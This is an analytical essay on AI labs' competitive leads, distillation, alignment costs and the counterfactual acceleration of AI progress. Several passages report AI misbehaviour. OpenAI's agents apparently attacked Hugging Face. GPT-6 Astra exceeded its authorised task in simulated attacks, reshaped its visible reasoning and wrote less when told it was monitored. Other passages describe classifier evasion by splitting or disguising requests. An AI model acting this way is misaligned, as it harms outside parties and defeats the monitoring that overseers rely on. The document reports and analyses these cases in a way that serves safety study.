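Staff take ideas with them when they change jobs. This probably matters more between American companies than between the United States and China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian cites research on 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much and have fewer chips for experiments. But those who return to China may be important, since the heads of both Moonshot AI and Tencent's AI research came back from the United States. Companies can pay people to stay or restrict where they may work next. Restrictions also make it harder for employees to leave a company that has become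 careless, which is bad for safety.

Distillation has caused the biggest dispute. The follower opens accounts with the leader's service and sends the model a very large number of requests to collect training data. Cheung (2026) writes in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* that the model's step-by-step reasoning is the most valuable part and the most expensive ability to build. In Senate testimony, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) described a report in which Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions of this kind. American companies treat this practice as a breach of contract.

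In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Reuters also quoted a US official who called distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several.

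The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has estimated how much distillation shrinks the American lead. According to ChinaTalk's summary, the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, and distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. The result is fairly close to the observed gap of around seven months, but the match is weak support because the estimate rests on little direct evidence and other ways of learning from the leaders' work could explain some of the same catching up.

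Leaders have made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for accounts that seem to be harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic still expects attackers to find ways around the defences. Resellers offer access through other countries, and researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding the reasoning is least effective for programming, where a customer can see which files the model edits and which tests it runs. A follower can train on those actions and check the code by running it.

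Hiding a model's reasoning also deprives honest customers and outside safety researchers of it. A leader could sell access only to customers it has checked, but Karnofsky's loop depends on people using the safe system widely. Holding a model back altogether has a similar drawback. Amodei said that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by withholding Mythos from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Withholding a model deprives distillers of new material, but it doesn't stop a rival that can build a comparable model by itself.

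### Stolen weights and rivals' chips

A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, gets the leader's capabilities without paying for the training. The thief can also make a safe model unsafe by training away its refusals. The leader regains its advantage when it finishes its next model, unless the thief still has access to its systems.

Better security protects a lead without making anyone's AI more powerful, which makes it unusually attractive for safety, but it can take time. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's share prospectus mentioned delaying the training of a new model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. A month is a large part of one American company's lead over another. Strict security also slows daily work if fewer researchers can see the model or the details of how it was trained.

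Weight security doesn't stop distillation, because distillers don't need access to the weights. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) adds that once one Chinese developer has gained an ability this way, others can distil it from that developer's model. The American company may then be able to block the first copy but not the later ones. Distillation also frees the follower's chips for other work, because the leader's data centres generate the training data.

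A rival with enough chips can catch up without copying anything. Estimates differ on how much time an advantage in computing power gives the leader. The Institute for Progress estimates that 16 times as much computing power gives a lead of 13 months, which works out to a little over three months for each doubling. At that rate, a leader whose advantage fell from 16 times to 8 would lose only about three months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the lead from a tenfold advantage at one to two years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to be only three to six months behind with a fifth of America's computing power. It points out that both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses, so the national total may be a poor guide to what the best-equipped lab on each side can do.

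Companies can defend this part of a lead by buying more chips, partly with revenue from sales, and governments can restrict a rival's supply. The researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that the long-run contest between open and closed models is mostly about economics, because revenue pays for further investment. Closed labs may also be able to train directly on feedback from their users, which developers of downloadable models would find harder to collect.

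### Does self-improvement widen a lead?

If AI does the leader's research, a small lead might grow into a large one, because the leader has the best AI for building the next one. Whether this has begun depends partly on how much AI is speeding up research.

METR's study of Anthropic is the strongest evidence that AI is speeding up AI development. After 11 weeks at the company, its researchers concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw nothing likely to block further progress within a year, but had little confidence in that finding.

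Other evidence points to a slower change. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, up from 23% in March, but it still considers people central to the work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark trends would predict. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

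Google has given differing accounts of whether AI is speeding up its AI development. In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. The situation may have changed in those weeks, or the two statements may be based on different standards. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement comparable to the October one.

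Faster research doesn't by itself lengthen a lead. Suppose two companies have the same number of chips, AI does all the research at both, and neither learns from the other. If one starts three months behind, it goes through the same stages three months later and stays three months behind, however fast progress becomes.

The gap in ability can still grow when the lag in time stays fixed, because faster progress means more improvement in the same number of months. To judge whether progress will keep speeding up, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought in 2025, asked how many times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research behind it doubles. If the answer is more than one, each improvement produces enough extra research to bring the next one sooner. If it is less than one, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability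 to find them, and progress slows unless developers add more chips.

For the lag itself to grow, the leader must get more research done at each stage than the follower does on reaching that stage. Having more chips would make this possible, as would keeping its best research model private. The follower would then have to rely on weaker tools and would have nothing new to distil, and no employee who left the leader would fully understand the discoveries its AI had made.

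But followers have an advantage too. If the leader sells its models, a company three months behind can use better research tools than the leader had at the same stage. Open-weight models give everyone some of the same help. Copying a discovery may also continue to take far fewer resources than making it, and AI that is good at hacking could make discoveries easier to steal. Google's brief return to first place in October suggests that competitors could still catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI then, despite the acceleration METR found at Anthropic.

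The answer may therefore depend on whether the leader keeps releasing its best models. If it stopped, most published estimates would miss the change, because they compare only released models. The measured gap could disappear even as the real lead grew.

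## What alignment costs and how it uses up a lead

A developer can use a lead to work on safety, but three months isn't enough time to do much. How long the lead lasts depends on how much safety work slows the developer down, and whether it does so once or continually.

### What counts as a cost

The alignment tax is whatever a developer gives up to make a system aligned. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes the two extremes. With no tax, the aligned system is as good as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment makes the system useless.

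The alignment tax on a single ability can be defined exactly. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax on reasoning as *J*(θ₀) − *J*(θ), where *J*(θ₀) is the model's reasoning score before safety training and *J*(θ) is its score afterwards. If the score didn't fall, the tax is zero.

Test scores capture only part of the cost. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike separates lost performance from the expense of development and the delay before deployment. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had drawn similar lines between performance, cost and date. A developer trying to keep a lead may pay in several ways:

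- Alignment takes researchers, chips and paid human feedback. Leike's rough guess is that InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3 itself.
- The finished system may run more slowly or cost more to run, for example because a second model checks its answers.
- It may refuse legitimate requests or do some tasks worse.
- The developer may leave a useful method alone because it would make the model harder to oversee.
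- Testing and repair may delay the release.

Leike suggests measuring lost performance as extra computation. If an aligned model needs *T*% more computation to do a task as well as the unaligned version, the alignment tax is *T*%. A model that must always answer twice and keep the better answer has a tax of 100%.

### How long a taxed lead lasts

Suppose a leader is *L* months ahead, and alignment work slows it to (1 − *t*) times its rival's speed. The lead then shrinks by *t* months each month, so the rival catches up after *L*/*t* months. A three-month lead lasts 30 months if the leader is 10% slower than its rival, but only three months if the leader's progress halts completely.

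| Starting lead | 5% tax | 10% tax | 25% tax | 50% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20 months | 10 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 3 months | 60 months | 30 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 120 months | 60 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 240 months | 120 months | 48 months | 24 months |

A developer that wants time for final testing has to keep some of its lead. If it is six months ahead, expects transformative AI in two years and wants to still be three months ahead at the end, it can lose three months over those 24, which is an alignment tax of 12.5%. If it starts only three months ahead, it can't lose any time.

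One-off work can save time overall if it lowers a recurring alignment tax. A developer that spends a month building automated tests, and so cuts its tax from 10% to 2%, recovers the month after about a year. Something similar happened with InstructGPT's methods. Leike writes that the process took about nine months for GPT-3, but later took three months because OpenAI could reuse much of the data and code.

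Release delays slow research if work on the next model has to wait for them. A company that releases a model every four months and holds each one back for two weeks would then face a 12.5% alignment tax, which would use up a three-month lead after six releases. If another team is already training the next model, research doesn't slow down, but the public still gets the safe system later, as it did when Anthropic withheld Mythos.

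A loss of performance lowers the model's level but doesn't necessarily slow its developer. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, safety training that shortens the tasks a model can handle by 10% sets the model back by roughly 17 days. The setback stays at 17 days if every later model has the same 10% shortfall. But a developer that uses each model to build the next may pass the shortfall on, and Leike warns that these taxes can compound. After five generations that each lose another 10%, the model could handle tasks only 59% as long as it otherwise would. It would be 2.7 months behind, which is nearly all of a three-month lead.

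The simple formula leaves out a lot. Rivals do safety work too, and only the difference between the two taxes matters. If the rival's tax is 5% and the leader's is 10%, a three-month lead lasts nearly five years. A follower that copies the leader also has less to copy as it gets closer, so it may close the last month of the gap more slowly than the first. Progress is also uneven. A 10% tax sets the leader back 1.2 months over a year, and one unusually good training run could easily make a bigger difference than that. Some race models, such as the one in Tan (2026), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, treat the tax only as a slowdown, though safety work sometimes brings in money that funds faster research.

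### Blocking dangerous requests

The drawbacks of Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* are some of the best documented of any safeguard in commercial use. These classifiers are AI models that screen a customer's request and the main model's answer, and stop the exchange if it would help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the first deployable version increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, the guarded system refused more than 95% of attempts to trick it into helping with chemical weapons, compared with 14% for the unguarded system.

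A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a design that needs much less computing power. It screens every exchange with a simple calculation on numbers the main model has already produced, which adds almost no computation, and passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate model for a closer look. The system ran in the background for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it flagged 0.05% of requests. It used 3.5% as much computing power as the paper's version of the older classifiers. If the older overhead was still about 23.7%, the new system adds less than 1% to the computing power needed to run the model. In some 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness, but no single trick that worked on all eight target questions.

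Wrongful refusals fell less clearly than computing costs. The 0.38% figure comes from the 2025 work, but the older system refused only 0.073% of traffic when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for comparison. Two intermediate designs refused slightly less traffic than the final one.

Safeguards also reduce how capable a model is for attackers. Before the redesign, people could get past the filters by breaking a request into pieces or disguising the answer, but this made the model perform worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a test of difficult science questions, but only 49% and 32.3% when testers applied two of these disguises.

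These classifiers only guard against certain kinds of misuse. Making a model's own aims trustworthy is a different job and may cost far more.

### Safety training and reasoning scores

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can damage unrelated abilities. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took open models already trained in step-by-step reasoning and trained them further on 1,000 examples of refusals. One dataset had very short reasoning followed by a flat refusal, while the other, SafeChain, had long reasoning. The table shows how their main model, s1.1-32B, did on three tests of mathematics and science and on 1,000 harmful questions.

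| Stage of training | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With short refusals added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals made the model very safe by this measure, but left it worse at reasoning than before it had any reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so nearly all of the tax was lost performance.

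The 7-point loss is less certain than it looks, because one of the three tests has only 30 questions, and three more wrong answers on it account for almost half the loss. Results also varied between models. SafeChain lowered the score of a model called LIMO by 8 points on one science test without reducing its harmful answers.

Much of the damage to reasoning may come from the training data. SafeChain's examples came from a DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues found that training another DeepSeek model on them lowered its accuracy by only 1 point, though it also did less to make the model safe. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) followed up by rewriting safety examples in the style of the model that would learn from them. Average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% higher than with ordinary training on one dataset and 21.2% higher on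 another, with no loss of safety. The further the original examples were from the model's own style, the more its reasoning worsened.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that better methods reduce the loss but still leave a slight one. The large figures mostly show how much damage a crude method can do. Huang and colleagues added safety training at the end, to small models, using a few examples. A frontier developer can mix safety into much more of its training, so its loss could be much smaller.

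### Keeping the model's reasoning readable

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers can read it, or have another AI read it, to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. Investigators used chains of thought to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Keeping a model's written reasoning informative takes computing power. For OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), researchers trained a family of models, the largest with about 100 times the computing power of the smallest, and compared them at equal levels of ability. A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. But it needed more computation per answer, and the same extra computation would have made the larger model slightly more capable. OpenAI calls this a "monitorability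 tax". The comparison ignores customers' longer wait for answers, and the researchers trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Alignment can also require developers to give up a training method. OpenAI tries not to grade its models' chains of thought during training, because a model under enough pressure to produce acceptable reasoning may stop showing what it is actually doing. This means going without feedback that might have improved the models.

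A developer could lose more of its lead by giving up *looped* models, which pass unfinished work through the same layers several times before writing the next word. More of their reasoning happens where nobody can read it. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, reports studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50 to 90% less computing power. If that held at the frontier, a developer that refused to use loops would need two to ten times as much computing power as one that did. The Institute for Progress estimate implies a little over three months of lead for each doubling of computing power, so refusing would use up between 3 and 11 months, and few American companies lead one another by that much.

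Other estimates are far smaller. A comment under *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture* estimates that one recent looped model gained about 30% in speed, which would be worth little more than a month. *The Specter Of Neuralese* cites a rough estimate by Claude Fable that doubling a model's layers by looping gains only 0.03 of a model generation, compared with 0.25 for adding real layers. These estimates differ too much for a developer to know whether keeping reasoning readable is a minor disadvantage or could lose it the lead.

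OpenAI used loops in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, but says it limited them to keep the reasoning legible. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of hidden computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI is therefore giving up some of the possible gain, but it could easily raise the number of loops later if competitors go further. Kahn points out that it would also have commercial reasons to do so, because business customers were complaining about their AI bills and rivals find it harder to distil a model whose reasoning they can't read.

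### Does the tax rise as models grow stronger?

Some costs are falling. The classifiers' computing needs dropped by a factor of nearly 30 between two versions. Leike also argues that most of the cost of aligning InstructGPT didn't depend on the model's size, so the same effort would be a smaller share of a larger model's budget.

But alignment methods can stop working. Leike expects that once models do work too difficult for people to judge, developers will need AI to help evaluate it. A company that has become fast at using the old methods would then have to build and test new ones, perhaps just when its lead matters most.

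Chain-of-thought monitoring is already losing value in this way. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models that predict text better in their first stage of training can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Later training can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. Both abilities are only indirect measures of monitorability, but the researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the first finding in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*.

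This could turn a limited slowdown into a recurring one. A developer can refuse to use loops and still improve its models in other ways. But better text prediction is one of the main ways models improve, so refusing it would slow progress on every later model. The alternative is to find another way to monitor the models. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports no promising backup at present and predicts that chain-of-thought monitoring will be inadequate within a year.

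Training might keep some of a model's reasoning readable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) aims to do this without substantially reducing the model's abilities. It also requires that the model not keep the ability to hide things while learning to write readable reasoning, but acknowledges that no training objective can guarantee this.

A high alignment tax matters less when the aligned system's job is safety research, because the system doesn't have to win customers. Leike gives an example in which automated alignment work would cost 1% of a new model's development budget. A 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%. A leader might therefore use an expensive, closely watched system for research and a cheaper one for ordinary business. The leader would need enough chips to run the extra work in parallel. If the research instead took 11 times as long, the lead could disappear before it finished.

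### When alignment pays for itself

The alignment tax can be negative. GPT-3 was hard to use because it was trained to continue text and did not reliably do what people asked, whereas InstructGPT did. People comparing answers preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Leike writes that most of OpenAI's customers also preferred InstructGPT to an unaligned model of similar size.

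That benefit came from making the model do what its user wanted. Restricting what users can do may have the opposite effect. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and the other two became more widely used. The products differed in other ways, so the safeguards may not have been the reason. Leike thinks even a 10% tax might lose a company many customers, because they can easily switch models.

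Customers should pay more for a reliable AI agent if the damage it prevents would cost them more than the extra price. Suppose one agent costs $1,000 a month and has a 1% monthly chance of making a $20,000 mistake, such as deleting a company's records. Another costs $1,100 and has a 0.1% chance. Including expected damage, the first costs $1,200 a month and the second $1,120, so the second is the better buy even though its price is 10% higher.

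Customers have little reason to pay more for a safer agent if the damage falls on outsiders, unless the law makes the customers liable. Hugging Face was one such outsider when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Customers may therefore pay developers to prevent everyday mistakes but pay almost nothing to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, which would mostly harm people who never bought the product. There is also little direct evidence of how much customers will pay for reliability, so a developer can't count on that revenue to cover the alignment tax.

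### What buyers can see

Customers also have to know which system is safer, and that can be hard to tell. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as the most intelligent and best-aligned model in the world, while the company's own safety report described a substantial fall in monitorability.

Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports mixed alignment results for Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many serious misalignment warnings as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it was also harder to trick. But in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra went beyond its authorised task and completed a simulated attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

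Astra is also much better than Sol at controlling its visible reasoning. It followed instructions to change that reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI had earlier said in *Reasoning models chain of thought controllability* that models' poor control over their reasoning was good news for monitoring. When testers told Astra that they were watching its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less.

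Fewer warnings can mean less misbehaviour or weaker detection. If a model misbehaves 100 times and a monitor catches 90% of the cases, the developer sees 90 warnings. The developer would see 45 if the model misbehaved half as often, or if it misbehaved just as often and the monitor caught only 45% of the cases. OpenAI said its findings don't mean that Astra routinely deceives users. The improvement may well be real, but a customer can't tell from the number of warnings alone.

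If buyers can't tell an aligned system from one that only looks aligned, a developer that pays for real alignment gains no sales from it, while a rival that pays only for the appearance can put the savings into its next model. Regulators may get information that customers don't. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, writes that the European Union's code of practice already requires developers to report on monitorability to the EU AI Office.

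## How a leader's investment speeds up its rivals

A leader can lose its lead without slowing down, because its success may speed up its rivals. They learn from it which methods work, hurry to match its products, and raise money from investors who have seen what AI can earn. Even its safety research may help everyone build more capable models. There is good evidence that rivals react in these ways, but much less about how much sooner dangerous AI arrives as a result, since many rivals might have made the same moves a few months later anyway.

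### Proof that something is possible

When nobody knows which of ten methods will work, a developer has to spread its researchers across all ten or gamble on one. A rival's success removes much of that uncertainty, even if the rival keeps its method secret.

When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning and the details of its training. But it disclosed that o1 had learned to reason through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. It also disclosed that o1 scored better with more training and more time to think. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later and released the finished version, R1, in January 2025.

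DeepSeek had started the work that led to R1 before OpenAI announced o1. In February 2024 it published the reinforcement learning algorithm that it later used for R1, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. OpenAI's announcement may have persuaded DeepSeek to put more effort into this work, but nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many months that saved.

A commenter on Anthropic's 2023 statement of its strategy pointed out that how much rivals gain from learning that something works depends on the problem. If there is one obvious way to do it, they then know most of what they need. But when it takes a clever trick, the news only prompts a few hundred smart people to look for the trick, and they still have to find it.

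### Products that make rivals hurry

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Google had built a similar chatbot, LaMDA, but had not released it widely. Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, according to press reports at the time. On 6 February 2023 Google announced a public chatbot, Bard, a day before Microsoft showed a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google react.

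Google's response to ChatGPT is the clearest case of a product changing a rival's behaviour, because Google already had the technology and had chosen to hold it back. It shows that ChatGPT sped up Google's releases, but not that it sped up Google's research by a similar amount. Christiano has argued that people were bound to notice how good language models had become, probably when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. If he is right, ChatGPT brought the excitement forward by less than four months. This is a better defence of releasing ChatGPT than of OpenAI as a whole, because OpenAI also built GPT-4.

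R1 put pressure on American companies in turn. It was free to download, and on 27 January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive and promised to "pull up some releases". Three days before R1 came out, he had already announced that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model, o3-mini, in about two weeks. OpenAI released it the same week Nvidia's value fell, but given the earlier announcement, the timing is not evidence that it was a direct response to R1.

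Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and about two weeks later Altman declared a "code red" of his own. According to press reports of his memo, OpenAI put off work on advertising and other projects to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. It released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped, but that the company had been working on the model for much longer and the code red was not the reason it came out that week. Simo had a reason to play down any panic, but a frontier model does take longer to build than the three weeks between the two releases. The memo is good evidence that a rival's success led OpenAI to move people onto its main product, but weaker evidence that OpenAI did more AI research in total.

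Google's burst of releases in autumn 2026 is even harder to interpret. Google began the autumn behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was its fourth model in seven weeks. Competition is the natural explanation, but faster research would also have led to faster releases, even with no rival ahead. Google credited the unusually strong results of one of these models to more computing power and organisational investment, which it may have increased because it was behind. Its AI chief later gave much of the credit for recent gains to AI's help with research.

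### Money, chips and people

A successful product also makes investors more willing to fund AI, and some of them fund rivals of the company that made it. By September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was planning an offering at more than $1 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Fortune (2026) described the two as racing to go public because the first to list might have an advantage with investors.

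In the short run, a leader's spending can slow its rivals down. The supply of advanced chips is limited in any one year, so a careful company that buys 100,000 of them leaves fewer for everyone else. Hiring experienced researchers has the same effect. Over several years, though, large orders encourage chipmakers to build more factories and high salaries encourage more people to enter the field, so the leader's spending increases the supply available to its rivals. A company that expects transformative AI within a year could reasonably give more weight to the short-run effect, but most of the industry's investment began well before that point.

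### Safety methods that also raise capability

The longest argument about acceleration concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Christiano helped to develop the method at OpenAI from 2017 to make AI do what people want, and OpenAI later used it to train InstructGPT and ChatGPT. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short commentary from the time, recommended the work even to people who cared only about capability, because the small version of InstructGPT compared so well with the much larger GPT-3.

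In early 2023 Christiano defended this work against the charge that it had done more harm than good. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until someone has tried the basic solutions, and that others would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important. He made what he called wild guesses that his part in RLHF and early language model training between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days (0.3% of three years is about three days).

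Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the effect was much larger. He argued that RLHF was almost the only real difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft that brought in about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because OpenAI trained it to talk directly with users, made it easy for many more people to try, and released it when the public hadn't noticed how far models had come since GPT-3. He thought simply training the model on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

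The two disagreed less once they compared numbers. Habryka put total AI investment for 2023 at $200 to $500 billion, so his $10 billion of new money increased it by 2 to 5%. Christiano was probably willing to accept that, and estimated that it would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Allowing for other effects, he guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money went more directly into building very powerful AI than most AI investment did, and he worried that it brought in large companies less careful than the existing labs.

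Evidence on the original disagreement soon appeared but settled little. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot was hostile to some users, and someone outside the company guessed that Microsoft had built it without RLHF. Habryka took the hostility as a sign that a chatbot without RLHF wasn't fit to sell. Others answered that Microsoft had probably trained it badly, because earlier models without RLHF lacked some of its faults.

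In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the alignment company Conjecture objected to Christiano's reasoning more generally. It argued that an obvious idea can go untried for a long time because so few people work at the cutting edge, and that small early gains have large consequences later because AI progress grows exponentially.

The point about exponential growth is weaker than it sounds. Suppose AI ability doubles every year and a new method raises it by 10%. The gap in ability between the worlds with and without the method grows every year, but the method brings every later milestone forward by the same 50 days. The time saved would grow only if the method also raised the rate of progress, for example by attracting investment, as Habryka thought ChatGPT had done.

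### Estimating counterfactual acceleration

The *counterfactual acceleration* from an action is how much sooner the world reaches some level of AI because of it. Estimating this requires knowing how much the action speeds up the field and how long it would have been before someone else had the same effect.

Suppose a leader releases a product that makes its rivals raise their research spending by 10%. Good researchers and chips are scarce, so the extra money speeds up the field by only 4%. Suppose also that another company would have released something similar nine months later. The field then makes 9.36 months of ordinary progress in those nine months, so every later milestone arrives 0.36 months, or about 11 days, sooner.

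The answer changes a great deal with the date of the replacement. For a milestone that would otherwise be ten years away, the results are:

| Time until someone else releases a similar product | How much sooner the milestone arrives |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 days |
| 9 months | 11 days |
| 2 years | 29 days |
| Never | 4.6 months |

Nobody can observe when someone else would have done what the leader did, so people tend to estimate that date from their general view of technology. Christiano thinks underlying conditions such as cheaper computing mostly determine what happens, so someone else would usually have done the same thing soon. He described Habryka as giving chance a larger role.

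These estimates can also mislead when several companies use them. Suppose four companies could all release the same product within a month of one another. Each can truthfully say that holding back alone would delay the product by at most a month. But if all four held back for a year, the product would arrive a year later. Conjecture made this point about alignment researchers, whose small accelerations of AI progress would add up if each researcher excused their own this way. A company's small counterfactual effect is therefore a reason to doubt that it can slow the field alone, but it is little evidence of what an agreement could achieve.

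The effect also depends on when the days are lost. In the example, the field gets through nine months of progress more quickly and then continues at its usual pace, so safety researchers have 11 fewer days with the models of that period but as much time as before with the more dangerous models that follow. Christiano thought that losing a week in 2018 did little harm, because so few people were then working to reduce the risk. Losing a week in 2026 does more harm. Business Standard reports that Amodei saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently as agents. By September 2026 he thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could substantially reduce the danger. Governments are an exception. They lose the 11 days whether the speedup comes early or late, because passing a law takes about as long whatever models exist.

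### Does holding back store up a later jump?

An *overhang* is capability that developers haven't yet built but could quickly get from existing chips, money and ideas. Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would have created one, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and spent less on it, then spent far more once they realised their mistake. He would rather have transformative AI arrive when a training run costs $10 billion than when it costs $1 billion, because a field that spends little can increase its spending very suddenly. He guessed that effects like these cancel most of the benefit of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF.

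Suppose a developer gets half of its progress from better chips and half from research, and it stops both for a year. Chipmakers carry on, which creates an overhang. When the developer starts again, it can buy the new chips and make up six months of progress in, say, two months, on top of two months of normal progress. It is then six months behind where it would have been without the pause, which is half of the original delay. But it has made eight months of progress in two, which leaves little time to test each new model before the next.

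Conjecture replied that using up an overhang is the same as discovering capabilities sooner. Its example was asking a model to reason step by step before answering. For a few years, this trick was little known outside a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon. When it became widely known, developers trained their models to reason this way, and the models improved significantly. Conjecture thinks the delay slowed progress drastically. It also objects that nobody can tell in advance which capabilities are safe to bring out.

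The overhang argument is much stronger for chips than for ideas. Chips keep improving while one developer waits, but a method that nobody has discovered can't suddenly come into use. The argument about money depends on people underestimating AI, as they did in 2022. Investors ready to value one AI company at nearly $2 trillion are unlikely to still be making that mistake, so a developer can't easily use the argument to justify a release today.

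### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic said early on, in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to "advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research without releasing it. It offered Claude to customers only after the model's lead over publicly available AI had narrowed. The company also wrote that it couldn't be so cautious that safety researchers were left with models far behind the frontier.

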